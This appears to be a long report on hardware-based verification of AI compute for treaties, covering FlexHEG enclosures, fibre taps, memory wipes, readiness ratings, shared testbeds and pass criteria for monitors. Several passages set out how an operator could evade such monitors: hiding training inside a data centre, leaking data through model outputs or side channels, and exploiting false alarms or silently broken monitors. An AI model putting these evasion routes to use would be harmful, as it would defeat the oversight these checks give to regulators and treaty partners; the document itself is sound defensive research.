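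Shared control can let a minority block updates. Suppose five states control the rules and every update needs four signatures. One state with two allies couldn't rewrite the rules, but any two states could block an urgent security fix. By blocking updates, they might also be able to shut down everyone's chips, because *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could stop working unless they receive an update every three months or so. Aarne and Petrie therefore consider letting the old version run for longer when the parties disagree, and falling back on a baseline set of rules that would serve as a bill of rights for chip owners.

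## Choosing between the chip itself and devices added around it

Whether two sides will accept any of these safeguards depends partly on where the mechanism is placed. A mechanism inside the chip has access to the most information, but either side can build an external device and fit it to chips already in use.

### Six possible locations

| Location | What it can see | Whom the parties must trust | Lead time | Does it fit chips already sold? |
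|---|---|---|---|---|
| New circuits on the chip | Almost everything inside the chip | The chip's designer and factory | About 4 to 8 years to displace older chips | No |
| Firmware on an existing security processor | Potentially everything inside the chip | The chip maker, which signs the firmware | About a year, by Petrie's estimate for licensing | Yes, if the chip has secure boot |
| Monitor in the memory package | Weights and intermediate results | The memory maker | A new generation of memory | No |
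| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | Data and instructions entering or leaving the chip | The makers of the processor and the enclosure | 1 to 3 years for a basic enclosure, longer for the whole design | Possibly |
| Network card | Traffic between servers, and perhaps the chip's memory | The card's maker | Probably shorter than for a new chip | Often |
| Taps on the building's fibre | Data entering or leaving the building | Each side's own devices, and the guards | Weeks or months is the aim | Yes |

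New circuits on the chip would be the hardest to bypass, because an attacker would have to alter signals that never leave the silicon. Firmware could be deployed sooner and could access much of the same information. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says that Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which can access everything in the GPU. But outsiders would struggle to confirm that firmware on a proprietary chip does what its maker claims.

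The memory package is a less obvious place for a verification mechanism. AI chips keep a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked beside the processor. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this memory (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*), so one design could serve many brands of AI chip. A small processor in the memory could save the snapshots that Shavit's scheme needs and recheck a random sample of the chip's calculations. Current memory has little or no computing ability, though manufacturers are trying to add some.

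Network cards already handle up to 800 gigabits a second, and operators can replace them. Amazon, for example, uses its own cards in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. But the GPUs in each of these racks exchange data over separate links, so a network card would miss most of the traffic of a job that fits in one rack. A card can sometimes read the GPU's memory directly, but in early 2025 Nvidia's confidential computing, which protects customers' privacy, blocked other companies' devices from doing this.

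### The FlexHEG design

The most ambitious proposal, flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), puts an AI chip and a guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure. David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad, came up with the original concept. ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part study of it, published in April 2025.

Suppose chip 4071 will train a model with 255 other chips. The operator first declares which devices will send data to which. The guarantee processor beside chip 4071 reads this list and finds the public keys of the devices that chip 4071 will send to, either in a local table or by requesting approval from an outside authority. It then generates a random session key and sends each approved device an encrypted copy. Chip 4071's data is encrypted with this key before it leaves the enclosure, so devices not on the list can't read it.

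Incoming data and instructions pass through a component called the interlock, which is the only way into the AI chip. The interlock decrypts them and holds them briefly in a buffer that the guarantee processor can read. The guarantee processor can record what it reads, or block an instruction that breaks a rule. Results also leave through the interlock. At the end of the job, the guarantee processor signs a certificate that, for example, the training took fewer than 10^26 operations. The design doesn't depend on how the AI chip works internally, so it could suit several makes of chip.

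The interlock has to keep up with the chip's traffic, which is harder the closer it sits to the chip. *Technical Options* roughly estimates that encrypting all of an H100's traffic with its memory would take computation equal to about 11% of the chip's computing power, compared with 3% for traffic with neighbouring GPUs and 0.5% for traffic with the rest of the server. An interlock on the link to the rest of the server would therefore need much less computing power, but it would miss traffic that stays between the GPUs.

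The guarantee processor could check the work in several ways. The simplest is to keep detailed logs for a human auditor. It could also scan the developer's code for signs of forbidden work, or require developers to use approved software that blocks such work. Alternatively, the developer could declare how each calculation feeds into the next, so that the processor only has to test that declaration. Rechecking the work of one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell chip would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power.

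The owner can use the guarantee processor only to prove claims, or the parties can load rules for it to enforce. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* leaves open who sets these rules, which could be anyone from the chip's owner alone to a quorum of states. A rule change takes effect only if enough of the authorised parties sign the new firmware. The parties might require two signatures for a security fix and five for a new limit on training. An update can also change who must approve later updates, so a careless approval could be hard to reverse. The three-month deadline for installing updates is adjustable, so the parties could shorten it in a crisis.

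*Technical Options* suggests detecting back doors by comparing the guarantee processor's published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. It also suggests using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the answer that at least two of them give.

Most of FlexHEG remains unbuilt. An existing prototype measures a chip's power use from outside, which is far from controlling its data. *Technical Options* lists four projects still to complete: a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, an accurate record of how calculations fit together, and software that checks this record against the rules. Engineers would then have to combine the parts and install them in data centres. The study aimed for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres planned for the rest of the decade, but that date now looks unrealistic for the full design.

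### The case against a chip that both sides trust

Naci Cankaya of MIRI argued in 2026 that researchers should largely stop trying to build processors that two rival states can both trust. Cankaya's reasons concern chip manufacturing, the history of nuclear arms control, and time.

Researchers have demonstrated that a saboteur in a chip factory can change how a circuit behaves by altering the chemical treatment of the silicon, without adding components or changing the layout. The change is nearly impossible to find, even with an electron microscope. Publishing the chip's design doesn't help, because the sabotage happens during manufacturing.

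*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the available defences and finds that no single technique gives enough protection. Its conclusion is more hopeful than Cankaya's. It proposes several layers of checks, carried out by neutral authorities and strictest for the most critical chips. These checks could make sabotage much harder, but they would not prove that a particular chip is free of it.

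Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem in confirming that an object is a real warhead without learning how it works. They need an instrument that measures the object and reveals only a yes or a no. The owner fears that the instrument will leak secrets, and the inspector fears that it will give a false answer. According to Cankaya, three decades of research have failed to produce an electronic system that both sides trust and that is more complex than an extremely simple custom chip. A guarantee processor that inspects an AI chip's traffic would be far more complex than that.

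New chips also take a long time to develop. *Design Conductor* (2026) estimates that bringing a leading-edge design to market costs well over $400 million and takes 18 to 36 months, even with hundreds of engineers. That is too slow for rival states that need an agreement within a year or two.

This is a strong argument against the United States and China relying on a shared chip. It is much weaker when an American regulator is checking an American company, since both already depend on chips from Nvidia and TSMC.

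### Letting each side watch the other's devices

Cankaya proposes instead that each side use its own digital devices and watch what the other side's devices send and receive. The components that both sides must trust are simple enough to inspect. A passive optical splitter can be two strands of glass fused together so that some light leaks from one into the other. It copies the signal without transistors or firmware, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. Other optical parts let light travel in only one direction, so a device can receive data but not reply.

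Suppose a customer sends a question to a model in a monitored data centre. The check would work as follows.

1. A tap on the data centre's fibre hashes the question and the model's reply as they pass.
2. The hashes go to the verifier along a fibre with a splitter, which gives the prover an identical copy. The prover recalculates the hashes to confirm that the tap has sent nothing else.
3. The prover keeps the original data, and the hashes serve as commitments to it.
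4. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover loads the matching data into an isolated room in its own building, where each side has its own computers.
5. Both sides' computers compare the data with the hashes, rerun the work and decide whether it followed the rules.
6. If the two verdicts agree, the result leaves the room. If they differ, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

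The verifier can rely on the verdict because its own computers produced it. The prover doesn't have to trust those computers, because they can send out only a verdict that the prover's computers have confirmed.

The tap must also remove hidden messages from the technical labels on internet traffic. Some of these labels have to be random for security reasons, and a side that chose them alone could use them as a code. The prover and verifier therefore choose them together. Each commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers and write a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, 0110 and 1011 give 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's.

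Existing network devices can handle the volume of data. Cankaya estimates in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that 100,000 GPUs producing 200 million fragments of text a second would need a connection of about 400 gigabits a second. Devices that cost a few thousand dollars can process twice that. The financial industry already uses similar equipment. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse records its trading traffic with 60 network devices.

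Cankaya and four co-authors have so far tested their tap only in simulation, at about 39 megabits a second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the speed that the large cluster would need. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, they estimate that a hardware demonstration would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months.

### What the taps miss

The taps cover only traffic that crosses the edge of the data centre, so they can't prevent hidden work inside it. They are meant to stop the results from getting out. Blocking large transfers would make it hard to steal a finished model, but an experiment's useful result may be a single word, such as which of two training methods worked better. An owner could also use a hidden model without taking it out of the building. More taps on the internal network would help, but that network carries much more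 data and is more sensitive to delays.

The owner might also hide data in a model's ordinary answers, because a rerun that allows for small rounding differences leaves a little freedom in which words the model produces. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives a worst case in which a cluster of 200,000 GPUs leaks about 40 megabits a second, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Exactly repeatable inference would prevent most of this leakage, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek has released software for it that reportedly slows inference only slightly.

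The scheme assumes that data can leave only through the tapped fibres. A hidden radio or a signal on the power cable would bypass them. The two sides would therefore have to monitor continuously who enters the building, what they touch, how the cables run and whether the servers give off unusual radio signals or sounds. Cankaya considers it realistic to hold such leaks below a few thousand bits a second, but not to stop them completely. The two sides would have to trust guards, sensors and a fence instead of a chip. States have long experience of these, but may be reluctant to let a rival's inspectors near a military data centre.

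One reader of MIRI's draft asked whether the scheme would rule out training across several data centres, because the verifier couldn't be sure that data passing between them wasn't also going to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that very large clusters will probably make such training unnecessary, and that if they don't, verifiers could tap randomly chosen links. The first point is doubtful, because Google and Nvidia have already trained models well across distant sites. Another reader pointed out that a cheater could hide among false alarms until the verifier learned to ignore them. In the draft, MIRI calls for an agreed procedure to separate faults from cheating, but doesn't provide one.

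Verifiers also can't install taps in a data centre they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten consider hidden sites the weakest point of any agreement based on hardware. They report that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Licences enforced inside the chip have a clear advantage here because they also work at hidden sites.

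### How long each route would take

| Estimate | What it covers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Aarne, Fist and Withers (2024) | Developing secure chips, then spreading them widely | 18 months to 4 years, plus 4 years |
| *Technical Options* (2025) | Adding a mechanism to leading chips, then displacing older chips from frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years |
| *Design Conductor* (2026) | Bringing one new leading-edge chip to market | 18 to 36 months |
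| MIRI (2026) | Installing taps and other add-on devices | Weeks or months, as a design requirement |

If chip makers started at the beginning of 2027, the 2024 estimate would put widespread deployment between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. *Technical Options* gives a range from late 2030 to late 2034. It allows one to four years for the design work, then 2.7 to 3.9 more years for older chips to stop being useful for frontier AI. The second period assumes that the stock of computing power keeps growing as fast as it has. If growth slows, older chips will stay useful for longer.

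AI may shorten the design work. *Design Conductor* describes an AI agent that designed a simple processor on its own. Even with faster design, the millions of chips already in use would remain.

MIRI's figure is a goal for the engineers, so it isn't directly comparable with the other estimates. Harack and colleagues more cautiously expect that, if governments make a serious effort, purpose-built devices added to existing sites could make verification in data centres possible within a few years. Added devices are therefore the only realistic basis for an agreement between rivals this decade. Work on the chips should still start now, because it takes so long and because added devices can't cover hidden sites.

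### Ansari's readiness ratings

In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms on a scale adapted from engineers' technology readiness levels. "Deployable now" means that a production system or working prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "need research" are plausible but have no working prototype, and for "speculative" ones there is no clear way to build them.

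| Mechanism | Most mature version | More demanding version |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Deployable now | |
| Workload classification | Deployable now, with cooperative operators | Near-term, against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Near-term | |
| Power monitoring | Deployable now, for rough detection | Near-term, for recognising AI work |
| On-chip metering | Needs research | |
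| Location checks | Near-term, by timing replies | Needs research, in tamper-resistant hardware |
| Chip registry and supply-chain tracking | Deployable now, using trade data | Near-term, as a full registry |
| Trusted execution environments | Needs research | |
| Proof of training | Needs research | |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | |
| Attestation tied to a licence | Near-term, on existing security features | Needs research, against strong attackers |
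| Joint approval of training runs | Speculative | |
| Physical inspection | Deployable now | |
| Refusal of access by cloud companies | Deployable now | |
| Limits on links between chips | Near-term, with external equipment | Speculative, in the chip |
| Off-switches in the chip | Needs research | |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Needs research | Speculative, for political reasons |
| Export controls | Deployable now | |
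| Licences for large training runs | Deployable now, as a reporting rule | Needs research, if hardware enforces them |
| Controls on chip factories and their equipment | Deployable now, in part | Near-term, for full control of production |

Nine of the 20 mechanisms have a version that is deployable now, and none of the nine requires a new function in the chip. The mechanisms that a treaty between rivals would need most, such as on-chip metering and proof of training, still need research. Being deployable doesn't mean that a mechanism works well. Export controls are deployable now, but smugglers still get round them.

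Ansari based the ratings on published work from 2022 to 2026, without testing the mechanisms, and chose the more cautious rating where sources disagreed. Some of the evidence is out of date. For example, the low rating for trusted execution environments rests partly on the claim that Nvidia's version can protect only one GPU at a time, but current servers can protect groups of eight. The list also leaves out network taps. They would probably count as near-term on Ansari's scale, since most of the parts are already on sale and the remaining work is mainly building the device and trying to defeat it.

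## Building a shared testbed

A testbed is a working installation where engineers build and measure verification mechanisms, and let other people attack them, before anyone relies on them. Most of the evidence on these mechanisms so far comes from simulations, small numbers of rented chips and manufacturers' own measurements. For example, researchers have tried workload classification on groups of at most eight GPUs, and have only simulated the network tap for whole data centres.

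### Why separate demonstrations are not enough

Mechanisms that each work on their own can interfere with each other. Nvidia's confidential computing, for example, can help attest which model a server has loaded, but it has blocked other companies' network cards from checking the work in the GPU's memory. Network taps might also conflict with the encryption of network traffic that the strictest proposed security level for AI data centres requires. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports this finding from a two-day workshop in Berkeley, where about 40 people planned verification for future treaties.

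Memory wiping, which is meant to erase any hidden work from a cluster, also gets harder as the system grows. The verifier makes the operator fill a machine's memory with numbers calculated from a random seed, then asks for the numbers at random locations. The deadline for each answer is too short to recalculate the number, so the operator must have stored it, which leaves no room for hidden data. This works for a single device, but Amodo Design's *Memory Wipes* points out that in a rack, the operator could move hidden data between disks ahead of the wipe, so every disk and server must be wiped at the same time. Network switches have memory too, and the engineers still have to work out how to wipe it.

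Researchers rarely control a real cluster. Someone who rents GPUs through a cloud service can run software on them, but can't open the server, tap its cables or watch the repair staff. Renting is also expensive at scale, since 1,000 H100s at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $26 million for 18 months.

Builders also tend to judge their own work poorly, because they test for the attacks they had in mind when designing it. Even careful engineers miss things. Amodo Design, a hardware engineering firm, had to correct its first published wipe times because the calculation left out part of a security requirement. Amodo had little to gain from hiding the mistake, but a company trying to win a large contract might look less hard for one.

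### Which parts lag behind

In 2026 Amodo published a status report on the engineering needed for Plan A, a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for a verified slowdown of AI development by the United States and China. The plan relies on network taps and on rerunning samples of the work they record. Amodo's report grades 17 engineering tasks. *Fides*, an open-source project that simulates a tap of this kind, counts four of them as active, six as not started, seven as not on track and one as uncertain. That makes 18 grades for 17 tasks, so one of the counts must be wrong, but most of the tasks are either not started or not on track.

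| Grade | Examples |
|---|---|
| Active | Methods for rerunning work; ways to cope with inference that isn't exactly repeatable |
| Not started | New kinds of tap; exactly repeatable inference software; attacks on the rerunning method |
| Not on track | Security of the servers that rerun the work; proof that taps are correctly installed; physical security and audits; detection of hidden signals; reporting |
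| Uncertain | Memory wipes |

The mathematics is further along than the engineering. According to *Fides*, six of the tasks are entirely physical, so no software project can advance them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the monitoring technology will be ready in one to two years. That looks optimistic unless many more engineers join, because most tasks are late or not started. Cankaya describes the field as tiny and short of talent and money. Amodo does this kind of engineering, so it has an interest in saying that more is needed, but Lucid reads the report the same way and has designed its own testbed around the gaps.

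### From simulation to a production cluster

A prototype normally goes through several stages, each more realistic and more expensive than the one before.

| Stage | What it can establish | What it can't establish | What it needs from the chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Whether the procedure and its cryptography work in principle | How real chips behave | Nothing |
| Reprogrammable chip | Whether a circuit design works on real signals | The final chip's speed and resistance to tampering | Details of any connection to the AI chip |
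| One server | Accuracy with real power, memory and software | The effect of traffic between servers | Signed firmware, for mechanisms inside the chip |
| Rack under real workloads | Whether the parts work together, and how much they slow the work | How often rare faults occur | Access to the links and switches between GPUs |
| Production cluster | False alarms, repairs and staffing in daily use | Whether other chips are hidden elsewhere | Repairs under warranty, and fixes for flaws |

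*Fides*, for example, simulates a device that declares it is running only inference but slips one training step into each reporting period. The verifier checks a random sample of the device's records and has about a 46% chance of catching it in any one period. Over ten periods, the chance of at least one detection is over 99.7%. The hashes and signatures are real, but the program generates the records of the chip's activity from published descriptions of training and inference. The demonstration therefore shows that the sampling works, but not that a real GPU's records would look like the simulated ones.

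The next stage often uses an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. A team could load the design of a FlexHEG guarantee processor onto an FPGA and feed it real data years before a factory could produce the final chip. The FPGA would usually run the design much more slowly, so the team still wouldn't know whether the finished processor could keep up with a GPU. Attacking the FPGA with a drill or probe would also reveal little about the final chip. For network taps, though, the FPGA may be the finished product. Participants in the Berkeley workshop compared FPGAs with smartNICs, network cards that have their own processors. The cards are easier to experiment with but less secure.

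Testing on real hardware soon reveals surprises. Amodo's engineers first tried their memory wipe on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, where it overwrote more than 1,900 MB of the 2 GB of memory. They then took measurements on a server with H200 GPUs. Their simplest method would have taken about 61 hours to fill 130 GiB of memory, because it has to compute roughly 2,000 numbers for every one it keeps. Dividing the memory into chunks made this much faster. From the measurements, they estimated that wiping the working memory of one tray of a GB200, a newer Nvidia system, would take 43 minutes.

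The disks were the main problem. One test drive was advertised as writing 4,000 MB a second, but it slowed sharply after the first 12 GiB and averaged about 4% of the advertised speed over the full terabyte. At that average rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of storage would take more than 24 hours to fill. A simulation that used the advertised speed would have predicted about an hour.

Testing on a rack adds traffic between servers, as well as jobs that weren't chosen to suit the test. Amodo Design is building a rack-scale pilot, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. The pilot combines network taps on a rack of H200s with DiFR, a method for checking a model's answers despite small rounding differences.

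Testing how a mechanism handles ordinary breakdowns requires a production cluster. If 5% of chips fail each year, a cluster of 10,000 chips will have about 500 failures a year, which gives inspectors the chance to learn to tell repairs from tampering, but two servers with eight chips each will have only about one failure every 15 months.

Much of the difference in progress between mechanisms comes from whether they need the chipmaker's cooperation. Anyone who owns a server can fit taps, power probes and seals to it. But an H100 rejects firmware that Nvidia hasn't signed, so a firmware meter or licence can't run on a real chip without Nvidia's help. Nvidia could supply a testbed with special chips that accept other firmware and carry separate keys, so that a key leaked from the testbed would be useless against chips already sold.

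### What a testbed needs

A testbed should have chips from several makers, because a verification method tuned to one design may fail on another. O'Gara and colleagues list the variety of chips and network layouts among the open problems for hardware mechanisms. For example, a single Cerebras accelerator has 900,000 cores, while one from SambaNova has 1,280 larger computing units, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *AI Testbed*. A classifier trained to recognize AI training on an Nvidia chip would probably need retraining for either of these. Any treaty with China would also have to cover Huawei's chips.

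The testbed should run real jobs. Users start work at odd hours, cancel it, and run software that crashes, and a mechanism has to distinguish this from cheating. Using real jobs also makes the testbed affordable, since the host can keep using the chips for its normal business. The host's users would have to agree to the monitoring, and some of their work may be too sensitive to include.

Engineers also need calibrated meters on the power cables and network links, separate from the mechanism being tested, to check the chip's own readings. If a chip signs a reading of 500 watts and the meter on its cable shows 600, they know something is wrong with the mechanism. The site should also record who enters and what they touch. A sudden change in the readings could come from a tester, a technician or a loose cable, and the records help engineers tell which.

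The host should be independent of the companies whose products it tests. It also needs spare parts, because tests of enclosures can destroy the chips inside them, and a host with only two servers will be reluctant to lose one.

Testers need legal protection because laws against unauthorised access to computers and against bypassing software protections can apply to researchers. The host, the operator and the owner of the firmware should give written permission before testing begins. The written permission should also specify how long testers must keep a flaw secret while the maker fixes it.

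Outside researchers should be able to use the data. A library of power and network recordings, labelled with the jobs that produced them, would let a university group test a new classifier without owning a cluster. The host would have to remove anything that revealed its users' work before sharing the recordings.

### Lucid's two testbeds

Lucid Computing, a start-up that sells verification technology, has designed the most complete publicly described testbed. It will sit inside a government-funded European research institute, which Lucid doesn't name, on a cluster that the institute uses for its own country's work. The project lasts 18 months and begins with two servers, each with eight H100s. Lucid will fit the servers with devices that support claims about where the computing happens, how the operator uses it and which model is loaded.

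Each server gets a management card built around an FPGA. The card starts before the rest of the server, checks the firmware of the other components, gives the server a cryptographic identity and signs its power readings. Auditors can check the server's physical location against that identity. Trusted execution environments in the CPU and GPUs attest the software and the model. A programmable network card and a second device limit and log the server's traffic without keeping its contents.

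Suppose the operator signs a declaration, called the job manifest, that one server will run only inference, with a particular model, from midnight to noon. A separate computer in the cluster, the assurance node, compares the manifest with the power readings, the network records and the attested model. It then issues a receipt that contains a hash of the previous receipt, so nobody can remove one from the series unnoticed. An operator who wanted to train a model secretly would have to make several devices produce false but consistent evidence, and the designers hope that this makes up for weaknesses in any one of them.

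Lucid builds the system and repairs the flaws that the attacks expose. The institute decides how to attack it and doesn't show Lucid the test plan in advance. Before testing begins, the two agree on rules for publishing the results. This is much better than a company testing its own product, but it is still not fully independent, because Lucid chose the claims and the design and would benefit commercially if others adopted the architecture. Outsiders also can't judge the institute's expertise or its ties to Lucid until they know which institute it is.

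Lucid acknowledges that 16 GPUs are far from a frontier cluster and that nobody has worked out how to extend such a system to 100,000 chips. It expects the hardest parts to be handling the number of devices and proving that each one is installed correctly. The small scale also limits what the project can show about false alarms. Two servers running for 18 months provide about 1,100 server-days of data. Even if they produced no false alarms, the true rate could be as high as 0.27% per server per day. At that rate, a cluster of 12,500 servers would have about 34 false alarms a day.

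A post by Amodo Design that refers to events of late July 2026 describes Lucid as already operating the testbed, but Lucid's own announcement describes the project as just starting. Neither includes test results.

Lucid also offers researchers free use of a cabinet in a commercial data centre in Sunnyvale, California. Lucid Labs' *Lab Access Program* describes it as a place to try out power monitoring, network equipment and physical audits under realistic conditions. The cabinet doesn't have the fast links that training clusters use, so researchers can't use it to study how large jobs look from outside.

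| Requirement | European testbed | Sunnyvale cabinet |
|---|---|---|
| Chips from several makers | Nvidia H100s only | No guarantee of any GPUs |
| Live workloads | Yes | No large GPU jobs |
| Power and network instruments | Built into the design | Space for researchers to install their own |
| Physical security | Attacks will include physical tampering | Researchers can study access controls |
| Independent host | Government-funded institute | Lucid runs the programme |
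| Legal cover and spare parts | Not specified | Not specified |
| Benefit to outsiders | Open designs, record formats and test results | Users must publish what they find |

The Sunnyvale cabinet is most useful to a student or small team with a device to install. Neither site has the variety of chips that a general testbed would need.

### Who should own it

A company can start quickly, as Lucid has, but its competitors may not want to hand over their products for testing. The work could also stop if the company ran short of money or changed its plans.

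The US Department of Energy (DOE) already has shared testbeds for AI hardware at seven national laboratories, with systems that range from single processors to hundreds of nodes. The chips come from Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Cerebras, Groq and several other companies. Some of the testbeds are open to outside researchers. At Argonne, near Chicago, researchers can apply for time on most of the AI systems. The department runs systems for every category of information up to classified data, and teams at the laboratories already attack AI models to find their weaknesses.

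These testbeds exist to find out how fast and usable the hardware is, so the laboratories would have to add taps, meters and tamper tests. But the laboratories have solved many of the practical problems, including how to work with competing chipmakers and how to keep secret and open work apart. Los Alamos and Sandia also have decades of experience with nuclear verification. However, China would be unlikely to accept the verdict of an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

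An academic consortium would probably be the most open of the possible owners. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Hardware AI Governance Lab*, for instance, aims to turn governance ideas into hardware designs and then early prototypes. Universities are well placed to do the simulation and FPGA work. But they rarely have a large cluster with live users, and they may find it harder to keep a serious flaw secret until the maker has fixed it.

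Having several states own the testbed would build the most trust between rivals, and nuclear testing offers a precedent. In 1963 American and Soviet negotiators tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismic instruments couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some sites. According to War on the Rocks, the Soviets offered three visits a year and the Americans wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests.

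The United States had meanwhile begun Project Vela, a research programme that paid for better seismic stations and for satellites to detect nuclear explosions. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists took instruments to each other's test sites and measured an underground explosion at each. In 1990, the two governments brought into force a 1974 treaty limiting the size of underground tests, with new rules for checking compliance. The experiment was one reason they did so, because it let both sides see the methods work on real explosions before depending on them.

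An equivalent for AI, in which each country fits its own devices to a cluster in the other, isn't realistic yet. Cankaya reports that mainland China has essentially no researchers working on verification for AI treaties, and American export rules could restrict what the two sides may share. A cluster's work also changes every day, whereas the scientists in 1988 had one explosion to measure at each site. A public laboratory is therefore the best owner for now. A second laboratory in another country should repeat its tests, so that a future partner doesn't have to rely on one government's results.

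### What it would cost

At first, the chips are a small part of the cost. At $2 per chip-hour, Lucid's 16 H100s would cost about $420,000 to rent for 18 months, and a few specialist engineers would cost more. Lucid's announcement gives no budget. A larger programme might resemble IFP's proposed $30 million programme for verification hardware.

Deployment would be far more expensive. In a summary of Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial hardware for an agreement between the United States and China would cost single-digit billions of dollars at most. MIRI wants the added devices to cost less than 10% of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1%. For a $10 billion cluster, those limits are $1 billion and $100 million.

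Governments already pay for some of the foundations, including the DOE testbeds and Lucid's host institute. According to Amodo, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government in July 2026 to support tools for pacing AI development. Money may still be hard to find. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that states currently treat AI security as a fairly low priority and will probably accept less expense for it than they did for nuclear arms control. But $30 million would be at most 3% of the cost of a deployment of $1 billion or more, and fixing a flaw found in the testbed would cost much less than fixing one found after the device was installed in thousands of servers.

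## Testing the mechanisms and deciding what passes

After engineers install a mechanism in a testbed, somebody has to decide whether it works well enough to rely on. A company that hoped to catch 99% of violations but caught 93% can find reasons to accept 93%. Testers can prevent this by writing down what would count as a failure before they see any results.

### From a claim to a published result

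A full test would have nine steps.

1. State the claim so exactly that everyone would agree on whether it is true.
2. Name the adversary, and specify its money, time, equipment and inside help.
3. Choose the evidence that the verifier will receive.
4. Fix the pass marks.
5. Measure how the mechanism performs with an honest operator and real jobs.
6. Let an independent red team attack it in any way the team chooses.
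7. Repair the weaknesses.
8. Repeat the measurements and the attacks, because a repair can create new problems.
9. Publish the results, including the failures.

The wording of the claim can determine whether an alarm is correct. Kimpson clamped a current probe to an H200 and built a monitor that raised an alarm whenever the current didn't look like the operator's declared work. While the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. Those alarms were correct if the claim was "this chip ran only inference", but false if it was "this chip did no training".

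A mechanism's builder shouldn't choose the attacks used to test it, so Lucid has left that choice to its host institute. Funders can also separate the two roles. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a British funding call for cybersecurity work, has a separate application track for red teams.

In a small example of repair and retesting, Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule to catch their hardest disguise and set its threshold so that it didn't relabel any of their recordings of honest work as training. But they designed the rule for that disguise, so its success doesn't show how well the classifier would handle a new one.

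### A test sheet for one claim

The sheet below covers the claim "this cluster ran only inference this month". Its entries are examples, and a regulator would have to choose its own.

| Item | Meaning | Example entry |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The statement under test | The 10,000 listed H100s ran only inference from 1 to 31 March; producing answers to train a model counts as training |
| Smallest violation | The least cheating that the test must catch | Training that uses 1% of the month's computing, about 10^23 operations |
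| Adversary | Who might cheat, and with what | The operator, who wants to avoid discovery and has $5 million, a year, the full design and spare equipment |
| Evidence | What the verifier can check | Power and network records, attested software, and reruns of random jobs |
| Missed violations | Share of staged violations that raise no alarm | Below 5% |
| False alarms | Alarms while the operator is honest | At most one per 10,000 chips a day |
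| Measurement error | Gap between the reported and true number of operations | At most 10%, for 95% of jobs |
| Slowdown | Output lost while the mechanism is running | At most 2% |
| Downtime | Chip-hours lost to the mechanism's faults and repairs | At most 0.1% |
| Information leaked | What the verifier learns | One yes-or-no answer a month, plus any records opened in an investigation |
| Cost per chip | Equipment, installation and staff, divided by the number of chips | At most 1% of the chip's price |
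| Expiry | When the pass lapses | After a year, or when the firmware changes |

To measure how often the mechanism misses violations, testers run real training and try to hide it. If the mechanism catches 59 out of 59 staged violations, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of violations like those, because 0.95^59 is just under 5%. If it misses one, they need 93 trials in total for the same confidence.

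The cut-off between normal and suspicious readings affects both missed violations and false alarms, so testers should choose it on one set of recordings and test it on another, preferably from different days. A simple reference that Kimpson built from four minutes of ordinary inference wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

### Checking that a quiet monitor still works

When a monitor raises no alarms, the operator may be honest or the monitor may have stopped working. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which a monitor raises alarms about permitted work, from silent ones, in which it misses training and gives no sign of trouble. His monitor learned what was normal from recordings of declared work. When he left one kind of declared work out of all the recordings, the monitor raised alarms almost continuously while the chip did that work, so the mistake was obvious.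 With other errors in the recordings, the monitor missed all 188 periods of hidden training and raised no alarms about declared work.

A verifier can expose a broken monitor with a positive control, which is work it knows is training. The working monitor flagged 100% of the control recordings, and the broken one flagged 0.17%.

The control must be hard to detect, though. In another trial, training had contaminated the recordings used to set the alarm threshold. The monitor still flagged over 99% of openly run training, but it missed all of one kind of hidden training. Testers therefore need controls that resemble the best-hidden work they know of. They should also repeat the controls after deployment, at times the operator can't predict. Someone has to witness the original recordings being made, because the operator controls the chip while the verifier records it.

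### False alarms in a large fleet

A mechanism that raises one false alarm per 10,000 chips a day would raise ten a day in a fleet of 100,000 chips, or 3,650 a year. The verifier would have to investigate each one. If each investigation took two people a full day, the verifier would need 20 people working every day, even if the operator were honest.

Existing monitors fall far short of this standard. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours on a single chip. At that rate, 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and the chip was active for only about half an hour of that time. Even so, the gap is so large that such a monitor could only be used to select chips for further checks.

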